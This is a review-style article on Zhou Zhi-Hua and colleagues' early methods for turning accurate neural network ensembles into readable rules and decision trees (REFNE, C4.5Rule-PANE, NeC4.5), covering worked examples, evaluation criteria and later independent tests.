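# Zhou Zhi-Hua's early work on making neural network ensembles understandable

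## Why accurate ensembles are hard to understand

A neural network ensemble combines the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same task, usually by majority vote. Ensembles tend to classify new cases more accurately than a single network, but they are harder to understand. Between about 2000 and 2006, Zhou Zhi-Hua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University in China, worked on this problem with colleagues there, chiefly Yuan Jiang and Shi-Fu Chen. They wanted to keep the ensemble's accuracy while giving people a readable model, either a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. One of their methods, REFNE, extracts rules from a trained ensemble. Two others, C4.5Rule-PANE and NeC4.5, use labels from an ensemble to train a rule set and a decision tree, respectively.

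### From one network to a vote

A common way to build an ensemble is bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in the 1990s. Bagging trains perhaps twenty networks, each on its own bootstrap sample of past cases whose correct answers are known. If there are 1,000 past cases, each sample consists of 1,000 random draws from them, with each case put back before the next draw. Some cases therefore appear two or three times in a sample, and about 37% do not appear at all. To classify a new case, the ensemble runs it through all twenty networks and takes the class with the most votes.

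*Ensemble Data Mining Methods* compares this to setting up a committee. If the members always agree, any one of them would do. If they are competent but go wrong in different places, the others can usually outvote the one who is mistaken. Suppose three networks are each wrong on 20% of cases, and their errors are independent. The vote fails only when at least two are wrong together, which happens with probability

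$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

so the error rate falls by almost half. Real networks do worse than this sum, because they learn from overlapping samples of the same data and the hard cases tend to defeat many of them at once.

*Ensembling Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wu and Tang, 2002) compared bagged ensembles of twenty small networks with single networks on twenty data sets, ten for classification and ten for regression (predicting a number instead of a class). Bagging was consistently better than a single network. Boosting, which trains networks in sequence and concentrates each new one on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, was less dependable, and it did worse than a single network on at least three classification tasks. A model's error includes bias, which remains even after averaging over many training sets, and variance, which depends on the particular training set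 used. Bagging lowered the bias on only two of the ten classification tasks, so most of its gain there must have come from lower variance. Voting cancels errors that one network picked up from its own sample, but it does little about errors that all the networks share.

An ensemble is, however, harder to understand than a single network. A network stores what it has learned in its connection weights. A network with 24 inputs (the number in one of those data sets, on German credit applicants), five hidden units and one output has 131 weights, counting the bias terms, and hardly any of them means much by itself. Twenty such networks have 2,620. Even someone who understood what every network does would still have to work out how their votes combine, because the networks that form the majority may differ from one applicant to the next. Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003), who introduced REFNE, called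 the comprehensibility of an ensemble "even worse" than that of a single network.

Discarding some of the networks does not solve this problem, because the prediction still comes from a vote among several networks. Zhou and colleagues' main finding in 2002 was that a well-chosen subset of an ensemble can outperform the whole ensemble. On the classification tasks, their selection method used about seven of twenty networks on average, and its error averaged 71% of a single network's.

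### What a tree or a rule gives the reader

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. Take an invented tree for predicting which borrowers will default. Has the applicant missed a payment in the last year? If not, predict repayment. If so, do the applicant's debts exceed half a year's income? If not, predict repayment. If so, has the applicant been in the current job for less than two years? If so, predict default, and otherwise repayment. The only path that ends in default is also an if-then rule with three conditions:

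> IF the borrower missed a payment in the last year AND has debts above half a year's income AND has been in their job for under two years THEN predict default.

A loan officer can apply this rule by hand, see which facts decided the case, and work out what would have changed the result. The officer can also object to a condition that looks wrong, perhaps because seasonal workers rarely stay in one job for two years. None of this is possible with an ensemble whose output is "default, thirteen votes to seven", even if the ensemble is right more often.

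The standard program for growing such trees at the time was C4.5, by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It tries the possible questions, picks the one that best separates the classes in the training data, splits the data by the answer, and repeats this on each part. It then prunes branches that seem to fit chance patterns in the data. C4.5 can also turn a tree into rules by writing each path from top to bottom as one rule, then dropping any condition that the rule does just as well without.

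Zhou (2005), in *Comprehensibility of Data Mining Algorithms*, a short encyclopedia chapter, defined comprehensibility as an algorithm's ability to produce patterns that people understand. The chapter argues that data mining is meant to help people make decisions, and that they cannot make good use of a pattern they do not understand. Most decision-makers are not data mining experts, so ideally the patterns should come in a form that ordinary people can follow. Earlier papers from the group gave more specific reasons. Zhou and Chen (2002), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks*, wrote that the black-box character of networks weakened people's confidence in building systems with them and held back their use in data mining. Zhou and Jiang (2003), in *Medical diagnosis with C4.5 rule preceded by artificial neural network ensemble*, stressed computer-aided diagnosis. All of these arguments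 are about use, so a readable model could satisfy them without describing what goes on inside any network.

### How researchers judged extracted rules

Rule extraction means producing if-then rules from a trained neural network or ensemble. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traced the field back to a routine that Gallant wrote in the late 1980s to explain a simple network's inferences. By the time Zhou wrote, researchers mostly judged the results by FACC, a framework named for the initials of its four criteria. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had set it out in a 1995 survey.

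| Criterion | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How well the rules mimic the network or ensemble | Share of test cases on which both give the same answer |
| Accuracy | How well the rules do on new cases | Share of test cases that the rules classify correctly |
| Consistency | How stable the result is | Whether rules extracted under different training sessions classify test cases the same way |
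| Comprehensibility | How easily a person can understand the rules | Number of rules, and number of conditions per rule |

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse. If an ensemble is right on 90 of 100 test cases and the extracted rules give the same answer as the ensemble on 92, the rules have a fidelity of 92%. With only two classes, either the rules or the ensemble must be right on each of the other eight cases. If the rules are right on three and the ensemble on five, the accuracy of the rules is 88%.

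Andrews and colleagues also sorted the extraction methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them. Pedagogical methods ignore the internal weights and use only inputs and outputs. A well-known example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree by querying the network and using its outputs as labels. Eclectic methods combine elements of both approaches. As Zhou noted, extracting rules from a network is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and the same holds for learning rules directly from the data.

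The pedagogical approach is the natural choice for an ensemble because it needs only the final answer, and it works the same way whether one network or twenty produced that answer. Extracting rules from the internal structure of each of twenty networks would yield twenty sets of rules and leave the vote among the networks unexplained. All three Nanjing methods work from the ensemble's answers.

### Are short rules easier to understand?

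Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting rules and conditions, without testing readers, even though Zhou defined it by what people understand. Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Freitas, in a 2013 position paper, listed several drawbacks of using model size as the only measure.

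Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, took up both complaints and ran a test. They used learning programs to generate 158 pairs of rules, typically a short one and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. Paid online workers marked on a five-point scale which rule in a pair was more plausible, and were told not to check the facts. Across five experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments. The researchers found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they found a weak preference for longer ones.

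This result concerns plausibility, which Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish from comprehensibility. They define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a model that always predicts the most common class is easy to apply but convinces nobody. The experiment therefore leaves open whether long rules are harder to follow. It does count against the idea that people will automatically accept a shorter rule, at least among lay readers judging topics on which they have no expert knowledge.

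Size does matter when researchers test comprehension more directly. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites work by Lage and others in which the size of rules and the repetition of terms affected how quickly, accurately and confidently people answered questions about them. It also says that lists of more than about ten rules can become surprisingly daunting. Layout matters too. In another study it cites, people who had to find specific conditions did better with structured if-then text than with decision trees or tables.

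A small experiment from 2026 varied the form of a model while keeping the number of inputs fixed. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, took formulas that predict loan default or fraud and presented each in four ways:

- a shortened formula with exponents
- a "directional rule", which is a sentence listing the features that must be high or low
- a scorecard with points for each condition
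- a tally of how many conditions hold

All four used the same features, yet the 36 respondents found the last three easier to understand than the formula. Respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a point-based form in 29%. AI researchers chose a point-based form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. A count of conditions could not have predicted either result, though the groups were small (14 and 20 people) and the study recorded stated preferences, not decisions at work.

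Counting rules is easy and repeatable, and a fair way to compare two rule lists of the same kind, such as one with eight rules and one with sixty. But the count is weak evidence that a doctor or a bank manager would understand either list.

### Three different tensions

Accuracy and fidelity can each conflict with comprehensibility, and they can also conflict with each other. These conflicts have different causes, though writers on the subject often speak of a single trade-off.

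Zhou's group set out to ease the conflict between accuracy and comprehensibility, which arises when someone must choose a model and the most accurate one is also one that nobody can understand. In *Ensemble Methods*, Zhou (2025) still describes it as common sense that an ensemble is usually significantly more accurate than a single learner, so people still face this choice.

Fidelity and comprehensibility conflict when rules must describe a particular model. An intricate model may need many rules to reproduce it, and a short list omits some of its behavior. In *RuleExplorer*, Li, Yang and colleagues study ensembles of decision trees and observe that methods that keep only a subset of the rules often lose fidelity. These methods also ignore rare, anomalous rules that can be crucial in applications.

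Fidelity and accuracy would conflict even if readers were willing to study rules of any length, because every real network makes some mistakes. In those cases, the rules can either copy the network or be right. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

The 2026 study also measured what was lost in each simplification, and its figures show that these quantities are only loosely connected. In the table below, performance is the area under the precision–recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model picks out the uncommon bad cases. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the loan data and 0.22 on the credit data. Fidelity here is a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) instead of a share of matching answers, where 1 means the simplified model ranks all cases in the same order as the original.

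| Form of the model | Loans: performance | Loans: fidelity | Credit: performance | Credit: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.380 | 1.000 |
| Shortened formula | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.377 | 0.820 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.381 | 0.744 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 | 0.303 | 0.375 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0.334 | 0.530 |

On the loan data, Lumadjeng and colleagues cut a formula from 42 features to about seven with almost no loss in performance, but turning the remaining features into yes-or-no conditions severely reduced performance. On the credit data, the directional rule performed as well as the full formula but ranked the applicants noticeably differently. A bank that only wanted good predictions in a readable form could adopt that rule, but an auditor who used it to learn how the original formula treats applicants would get a partly wrong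 answer.

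## REFNE: extracting rules from a trained ensemble

Before REFNE, the Nanjing group had a method for extracting rules from single networks, called STARE (statistics-based rule extraction). Zhou, Chen and Chen described it in *A statistics based approach for extracting priority rules from trained neural networks* (2000). STARE is pedagogical, meaning that it derives rules only from the network's outputs. Such a method must divide a continuous attribute, such as income, into ranges before using it in a rule. STARE could divide different attributes into different numbers of ranges, and it avoided dividing attributes unnecessarily.

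REFNE produces a set of priority rules. The reader checks them in order of priority and applies the first one whose conditions hold. This ordering keeps rules short, because a later rule doesn't need conditions to exclude the cases covered by earlier ones. But the reader can't interpret a later rule correctly without reading all the rules above it.

The group compared STARE with TREPAN on six data sets. Such comparisons were unusual. In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) reviewed 21 earlier pedagogical methods and found only three, including STARE, that their developers had tested against another pedagogical method.

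### From queries to rules

REFNE (Rule Extraction from a Neural Network Ensemble) applies the same idea to networks that vote. It starts by generating artificial cases and using the trained ensemble to classify them. A hospital may have only a few hundred patient records, but the ensemble can classify any number of artificial ones. According to Arzamasov and colleagues, both STARE and REFNE generate these cases more or less uniformly, which means drawing each attribute separately, with every value between its minimum and maximum equally likely.

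Some of these cases split the vote evenly, and REFNE has to break the tie before it can use them. It then divides the continuous attributes into ranges, forms rules and checks their fidelity. *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Bologna, 2021) adds that REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that REFNE breaks ties "gracefully" and has its own discretization scheme, rule form and fidelity check. Neither the abstract nor the two later summaries explain how these work, or whether REFNE orders its rules as STARE does.

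The following example is invented, and it uses simple stand-ins for the steps that those summaries leave open. Four networks predict whether a pump will fail within a month, based on its temperature and vibration. Eight random queries give these answers:

| Pump | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Votes for failure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 1.9 | 0 of 4 | runs |
| B | 42 | 7.8 | 1 of 4 | runs |
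| C | 55 | 4.4 | 0 of 4 | runs |
| D | 62 | 9.1 | 1 of 4 | runs |
| E | 74 | 3.2 | 1 of 4 | runs |
| F | 78 | 7.2 | 3 of 4 | fails |
| G | 88 | 4.8 | 2 of 4 | runs (after tie-break) |
| H | 95 | 8.6 | 4 of 4 | fails |

The four networks split their votes on pump G. Suppose each network also outputs a probability of failure, and these probabilities average 0.46. This is below one half, so the ensemble labels the pump "runs".

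The next step is to find the ranges. Among the four pumps that vibrate most (B, D, F and H), the label changes between 62 and 78 degrees, so the temperature threshold is the midpoint, 70. Among the four hottest pumps (E to H), the label changes between 4.8 and 7.2 mm/s, so the vibration threshold is 6.

The search for rules tries single conditions first. High temperature alone does not predict failure, because E and G keep running, and neither does strong vibration, because B and D keep running. The two conditions together pick out F and H and nothing else:

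> IF temperature is above 70 AND vibration is above 6 THEN predict failure.

To check fidelity, the method generates data for 200 new pumps that meet both conditions and queries the ensemble again. If the ensemble predicts failure for 191 of them, the rule agrees with the ensemble 95.5% of the time, which is enough if the required level is 95% but not if it is 98%.

If the tie over pump G had been broken the other way, the vibration threshold would have dropped from 6 to 4. A single tie has little effect among thousands of queries, but ties tend to occur near the boundary between the ensemble's two answers, where the thresholds are set.

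### The limit of three conditions

The limit makes rules easy to read, and it also keeps the search manageable. Take the German credit data, which has 24 attributes, and suppose a method divides each into four ranges. The number of possible combinations of one, two or three conditions is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\binom{24}{j}4^{j} = 96 + 4{,}416 + 129{,}536 = 134{,}048.$$

A computer can test all of them. Without a limit on the number of conditions, there would be about $6 \times 10^{16}$. Saito and Nakano set such a limit for the same reason in 1988, in early work on single networks that Bologna describes.

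The three-condition limit also rules out some patterns. Suppose an ensemble diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has at least four of seven symptoms. No rule with three conditions can match it exactly, because the diagnosis still depends on the other four symptoms. The rule "if symptoms A, B and C are present, diagnose the disease" disagrees with the ensemble only when the other four are all absent. If each of those is present half the time, independently of the others, this happens in one case out of sixteen. A method that accepts about 94% fidelity can use this rule, but one that requires an exact match will find none.

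Each REFNE rule is short, but there can be many of them. This may be why Arzamasov and colleagues list REFNE among the methods whose developers did not control the complexity of the resulting model.

### What the experiments showed

Zhou and colleagues tested REFNE on six data sets and reported that the outcome depended on how they configured it. Some configurations gave rules with good fidelity, which they said explained the function of the ensemble well. Others gave rules that predicted new cases even better than the ensemble did. Zhou summarized the results a year later, when he took up the question of which configuration to prefer:

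| | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | High | Moderate |
| Configuration 2 | Moderate | High |

Neither this summary nor the abstract gives percentages, names the data sets, or states the size of the ensembles or the settings that distinguish the two configurations. "Even better than the ensemble" could therefore mean better by half a percentage point or by five. Any gain limits fidelity, since rules can beat an ensemble only by disagreeing with it. If the rules are right on 93% of test cases and the ensemble on 90%, the rules' fidelity cannot exceed 97%.

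According to Arzamasov and colleagues, the REFNE paper does not compare REFNE with another pedagogical method, or report whether the ensemble made the rules more accurate than rules learned directly from the same data. The second comparison matters most to someone who only wants accurate rules, because without it they cannot tell whether training twenty networks first was worthwhile.

### How original was REFNE?

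Other researchers had already used ensembles to label made-up cases. In 1997 Pedro Domingos published CMM, which combines several rule sets learned by C4.5 and then trains a single new rule set on cases the combination has labeled. CMM draws these cases from the region each rule covers, taking more where there are more training data. Domingos tested it on 26 data sets, and it improved accuracy over learning a rule set directly. This sampling method doesn't work for ensembles of neural networks, though, because they have no rules to define the regions.

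TREPAN is closer to REFNE, since it can query any kind of model. Craven and Shavlik reported that its trees were comprehensible and kept high fidelity to the network, and Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis had already applied the method to ensembles. TREPAN generates its queries using estimates from the data of how common each attribute value is, so ordinary incomes appear more often than extreme ones, whereas uniform sampling treats all values as equally likely.

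Guido Bologna, a computer scientist in Switzerland, instead changed the network itself. He introduced the Discretized Interpretable Multi-Layer Perceptron, or DIMLP, in 1998, and by 2001 he was extracting rules from ensembles of them. In an ordinary network, each unit in the first hidden layer mixes many inputs, so the boundary between two classes can slant or curve through several attributes. In a DIMLP, each of those units receives a single input and passes on a value that rises in steps, so small changes in the input make no difference until it crosses the edge of a step. Every class boundary therefore lies at a known threshold of a single attribute, which can serve as a condition in an if-then rule.

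To extract rules, the algorithm first ranks the thresholds by how many training cases would change class on crossing them. It then builds a decision tree on the training cases, using the network's predictions as labels. Finally, it turns the tree's paths into rules and removes as many conditions and rules as it can. An ensemble of DIMLPs is mathematically a single DIMLP with one more layer, so the same procedure can extract rules from the ensemble's vote. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, note that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

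Earlier work had already queried ensembles and extracted rules from ensembles of neural networks. REFNE contributed a new combination of steps, including an explicit treatment of ties, and the finding that one method could favor either fidelity or accuracy. It also had a practical advantage over DIMLP because it can work on an already trained ensemble of ordinary networks, while DIMLP requires a special design from the start.

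### Can any of these methods guarantee fidelity?

With REFNE and TREPAN, users can only estimate fidelity from a sample. Suppose the rules agree with the ensemble on all of 1,000 random cases. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.3%. The user can be 95% confident that the rules disagree with the ensemble in fewer than 0.3% of cases, but only for cases drawn the same way. Uniform sampling produces many 20-year-old borrowers with thirty years in their job, and a bank learns little about its real customers from agreement on those cases.

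DIMLP offers more in principle, because its boundaries are known exactly and rules that reproduce it perfectly must exist. Zhou cited a 2000 paper by Bologna among several in which researchers claimed 100% or arbitrarily high fidelity. But the perfect set of rules could be enormous, and the extraction procedure fits its tree only to the training cases, so the match on new cases is imperfect. In Bologna's 2021 experiments, which also covered ensembles of decision trees converted into DIMLPs, average fidelity was often well above 95% but fell as low as 89.3%.

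### Later comparisons

Those experiments used eight data sets and ensembles of 25 to 150 models. The table below gives the best average accuracy for ensembles of DIMLP networks on three of the data sets, along with the accuracy and number of the extracted rules.

| Data set | Ensemble accuracy | Rule accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 85.8% | 84.4% | 20.4 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 93.4% | 92.3% | 18.3 |
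| Student performance | 92.2% | 91.8% | 18.5 |

Here the rules came close to the ensemble's accuracy but did not exceed it, whereas the rules from REFNE's more accurate configuration did. The two results do not contradict each other, since the methods and data differ, but they give reason not to assume that extracted rules will beat an ensemble.

The type of ensemble also affected the number of rules extracted. On Australian credit applications, a random forest, an ensemble of 50 varied decision trees, reached 87.2% accuracy and yielded about 77 rules. An ensemble of one-question trees reached 87.1% and yielded about 13. Someone who plans to extract rules would do better with the second.

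On the same credit data, Bologna and Hayashi raised average fidelity to 99.9% by combining the rules from five different models. But across the data sets where they tried this, it produced five to ten times as many rules as a single DIMLP ensemble.

Few other researchers extracted rules from ensembles of neural networks. Ulf Johansson's 2007 thesis did so for ensembles of twenty networks, using genetic programming, which evolves candidate models over many generations, to trade accuracy against comprehensibility. In 2012, Hara and Hayashi published a method for ensembles with only a few networks. Most of the later methods that Bologna reviews start from ensembles of decision trees, as does the more recent RuleExplorer. RuleFit, one of the tree-based methods Bologna reviews, reached 93% accuracy on the ionosphere data with 25 rules. DIMLP used fewer rules and reached 92.3%, which was not significantly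 different.

None of these comparisons included REFNE, but Arzamasov and colleagues tested uniform sampling, the kind it used. They trained random forests and boosted trees on small samples from 30 data sets, used these models to label artificial cases, and trained readable models on the real and artificial cases together. With 400 real cases, both uniform sampling and sampling each attribute separately, as TREPAN does, tended to make decision trees less accurate than training on the real cases alone, once the researchers had limited or tuned the size of the trees.

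The table below shows the same pattern for a program that looks for one good rule per data set. The score, weighted relative accuracy, is higher when a rule covers many cases and when most of them belong to the class of interest. Boosted trees supplied the labels.

| Training data | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 400 real cases only | 8.9 |
| Plus artificial cases, uniform sampling | 7.5 |
| Plus artificial cases, each attribute sampled separately | 8.4 |
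| Plus artificial cases close to real ones | 9.1 |
| Plus real cases without known answers | 9.3 |

The likely reason is that the first two kinds of artificial cases ignore how attributes go together, so a rule learner uses some of its limited number of rules on cases that never occur. Artificial cases close to real ones avoid most of this problem. They closed 20% to 60% of the accuracy gap between decision trees and the ensemble, and improved fidelity on real test cases. This evidence about REFNE is indirect, because the ensembles consisted of trees and the rule learners were different, but it suggests that uniform queries were a weakness of the design. Real cases that nobody had classified yet gave the best score, so a hospital with undiagnosed records could send those to its ensemble before generating artificial ones.

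## Twice-learning: training a readable model on an ensemble's answers

REFNE used its own procedure to turn an ensemble's answers into rules. C4.5Rule-PANE, which Zhou and Jiang published in the same year, uses C4.5 instead. It trains an ensemble, replaces the recorded classes in the training data with the ensemble's votes, and runs C4.5 on the result. PANE stands for "preceded by artificial neural ensemble". Zhou later called the approach twice-learning because an accurate model learns first and a readable one then learns from it.

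### The algorithm

Suppose there are $l$ past cases. Each consists of a list of attribute values $x_i$ and a recorded class $y_i$.

1. Train an ensemble $N^*$ on these cases. Zhou and Jiang used bagging, with one vote per network.
2. Run every $x_i$ through the ensemble and replace $y_i$ with the class that wins the vote, $N^*(x_i)$.
3. If desired, generate $m$ random lists of attribute values $z_j$ and label them with the ensemble's vote too.
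4. Run C4.5 on all $l + m$ cases to grow a tree, convert it into rules and prune them.

In step 4, C4.5 therefore learns from the set

$$S' = \{(x_i, N^*(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{l} \cup \{(z_j, N^*(z_j))\}_{j=1}^{m}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m}{l}.$$

The parameter µ is the number of artificial cases per real case. With 600 patients and µ = 3, the program generates 1,800 artificial patients, which make up three-quarters of the 2,400 training cases. C4.5 gives artificial and real cases equal weight. It does not use the recorded diagnoses, which affect the rules only through what the ensemble learned from them.

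In *NeC4.5*, Zhou and Jiang (2004) kept the first three steps but stopped at the tree. Exactly one path in a tree applies to each case, whereas rules that C4.5 has shortened one by one can overlap or leave gaps, so they also need an order and a default answer.

Zhou and Jiang tested C4.5Rule-PANE on diabetes, hepatitis and breast cancer, and reported that the rules did well on new cases. They were more cautious about NeC4.5, claiming only that its trees "can be" more accurate than C4.5's. Jiang, Chen and Zhou (2003), in *A Rule Learning Algorithm Based on Neural Network Ensemble*, described the same design for a Chinese journal and also reported strong results on new cases. The published summaries of these three papers include no error rates, but an independent test described below does.

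### When the ensemble's labels are better than the recorded ones

Twice-learning replaces recorded diagnoses with the predictions of an ensemble trained on those same diagnoses. Zhou and Jiang expected this to help when the training data is noisy or incomplete and the ensemble is more accurate than a tree trained directly on the data.

If 100 of 1,000 patient records contain a wrong diagnosis and the ensemble gives the true diagnosis for 950 of the patients, relabeling cuts the number of wrong labels from 100 to 50. If all the original diagnoses were correct, relabeling with the same ensemble would introduce 50 errors.

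The ensemble's errors may also differ in kind from clerical ones. Clerical mistakes are scattered, and C4.5's pruning can remove many of the branches they cause. An ensemble tends to mislabel groups of similar patients, and the tree can learn those errors as if they were a real pattern. Halving the number of wrong labels therefore doesn't guarantee a better tree.

Relabeling also fails if the networks memorize their training data. Because each bagging sample leaves out some records, only about thirteen of twenty networks train on any given record. If all thirteen memorized a wrong diagnosis, they would outvote the rest, and the error would survive. The networks have to stop training before that happens. In *Enhancing Classifiers through Neural Network Ensembles*, Onaci, Vidrighin and colleagues stopped training each network once its error on the records left out of its sample had stayed the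 same for five consecutive passes through the data. They say that Zhou and Jiang had also found five to work best.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, solved the same problem differently. They divided the training data into five parts, trained a model on four and used it to label the fifth, rotating until every case had a label. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. This requires 25 training runs, but no model labels a case it could have memorized.

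Artificial cases help when the training data is incomplete. C4.5 divides the training cases at every question, so it soon runs short of them. After four rounds of even splits, 600 cases leave about 37 in each branch, too few to place the next threshold precisely. With µ = 3, there would be 150. The extra cases let C4.5 locate the ensemble's boundaries more exactly, though they add no new facts about patients. This is useful only if those boundaries are better than the ones C4.5 would have found on its own, which is why Zhou and Jiang's second condition matters.

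### The test in Cluj-Napoca

Onaci and colleagues, at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania, built their own version of C4.5Rule-PANE. They trained ensembles of up to eleven small networks on 80% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They tried both C4.5 trees and PART as the readable model. PART builds a rule list by repeatedly growing a partial tree and keeping its best path as a rule. The table shows error rates on new cases with bagged ensembles and no artificial data (µ = 0).

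| Data set | C4.5 | C4.5 on ensemble's labels | PART | PART on ensemble's labels | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 39.4% | 36.7% | 38.5% | 36.2% | 35.3% |
| Heart disease (five classes) | 47.4% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Diabetes | 26.6% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Breast cancer | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Cars | 8.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

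Relabeling closed between 20% and 65% of the gap between C4.5 and the ensemble. The researchers repeated the experiment with weighted votes and with boosting. On the four medical data sets, relabeling lowered the error of C4.5 or PART in all 24 comparisons. The improvements were small, usually one to three percentage points, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck.

Individual figures are less reliable. PART trained on the recorded labels doesn't use the ensemble, so its error on breast cancer should have been about the same in all three experiments, but it was 4.3%, 5.9% and 4.6%. Relabeling improved PART on that data set by at most half a percentage point, less than the 1.6-point range across experiments.

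The most impressive figure in the study, a 32% relative reduction in PART's error on the car data, is also doubtful. An ensemble that is wrong on fewer than 1% of new cars will change very few labels, so relabeling alone should make little difference. With weighted votes, relabeling reduced the error by less than 2%, even though the ensemble was almost as accurate.

Boosting made the car results far worse, raising C4.5's error from 8.8% to 20.3% and PART's from 5.0% to 16.1%. Onaci and colleagues explain that a single network was already so accurate on this data that boosting stopped after one or two networks, leaving too little diversity. That may be why the boosted ensemble had an error of 2.4% instead of 0.7%, but it does not explain why a tree trained on that ensemble's labels was wrong more than eight times as often as the ensemble.

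### Do random cases help?

Onaci and colleagues report that error fell most at µ = 3 in the 2003 experiments. In their own tests of C4.5, the best value depended on the data set. Four or five artificial cases per real one usually worked well, and cut the error on the car data by up to 70%.

The car data are a special case, however, because they contain every possible car exactly once. Each car is described by six attributes with three or four possible values each, which allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Any randomly generated car therefore matches one in the data set. At µ = 5 the program draws about 6,900 cars, enough to include about 98% of all possible cars and nearly every car in the test set. The ensemble labels them almost always correctly, so C4.5 was almost certain to improve. On the four medical data sets, the error changed by no more than about three percentage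 points as µ went from 0 to 5.

Medical records are more typical, and random sampling can produce implausible patients, such as a 21-year-old with fifteen pregnancies in the diabetes data. The networks were not trained on anyone like her, but the ensemble still labels her by vote, and C4.5 learns from that label as if it were correct.

The problem grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose that nearly all real patients fall within half of the possible range on each measurement. With eight measurements, about one randomly generated patient in 256 falls within the realistic half on all of them. With thirty, it is about one in a billion. Lu and Lee (2025) also label uniformly random inputs in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. They say that such sampling works well with fewer than 20 continuous variables, and suggest looking for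 other sampling strategies beyond that.

This may help to reconcile the Cluj-Napoca results with the later experiments by Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, in which uniform random cases tended to make decision trees of limited or tuned size less accurate. An unrestricted C4.5 tree can grow extra branches for impossible patients while keeping those it needs for real patients. Its accuracy suffers less, but the reader has to get through a larger tree. Onaci and colleagues concluded that their system kept the readable models comprehensible, but they reported only error rates, not the number of rules or branches.

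### Leukemia: four rule sets and 34 patients

In *Generation of Comprehensible Hypotheses from Gene Expression Data* (2006), Jiang, Li and Zhou used C4.5Rule-PANE to distinguish two types of acute leukemia by gene activity. They had 38 patients for training and 34 for testing, and had narrowed the thousands of available gene measurements down to 30. They ran the method with µ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The four runs produced different rule sets, each of which classified 33 of the 34 test patients correctly.

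That is 97%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99.9%. A simpler method that classified 31 correctly would have been only two patients behind. The four runs all used the same test patients and the same small training set, so they aren't four separate confirmations. If they all missed the same patient, the last three runs add almost nothing to the first.

The four rule sets also use different genes. This hardly matters for prediction, and a doctor could use any of them. But the study was meant to generate hypotheses, and a biologist who wanted to know which genes to investigate would get four different answers and could not use the test results to choose between them.

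Lu and Lee's work suggests that this can happen when several measurements separate the classes about equally well, because a few random cases can then decide which one the tree splits on first. Every later split depends on that choice, so changing it can produce a completely different tree. The leukemia study was especially vulnerable to this because even at µ = 4 it had only 152 artificial patients, each described by 30 measurements.

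Their remedy is to draw fresh random cases many times for each question and keep the split that comes up most often. They also prove that each split settles on a single value as the number of cases grows. The proof assumes uniform sampling, one best split, and a tree program that chooses the best question at each step without looking ahead. It also assumes a fixed black-box model. With 38 patients, replacing a few people in the training set could change the ensemble itself, and drawing more artificial cases would not reveal that.

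### Forerunners

Others had trained one readable model on the output of many models before Zhou and Jiang did. In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born-again trees", which Bai and colleagues describe as the first attempt at the problem. Breiman and Shang used an ensemble of decision trees to generate additional cases and then grew a single tree from them. Domingos's CMM followed a year later and used rule sets instead of trees.

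The main change in C4.5Rule-PANE and NeC4.5 was to use neural networks as the first model. This helps when networks are much more accurate than trees, as they were on the car data. It also makes the approach's two benefits easier to separate. Relabeling corrects real cases, while µ controls how many artificial cases to add, so a researcher can test either alone, as the Cluj-Napoca group did.

### Model compression and distillation

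In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published *Model Compression*. They too trained a single model on labels from a large ensemble, but they wanted one small and fast enough for practical use, and they used a neural network, which is no easier to read. They made artificial cases by exchanging attribute values between similar real ones, rather than generating inputs purely at random.

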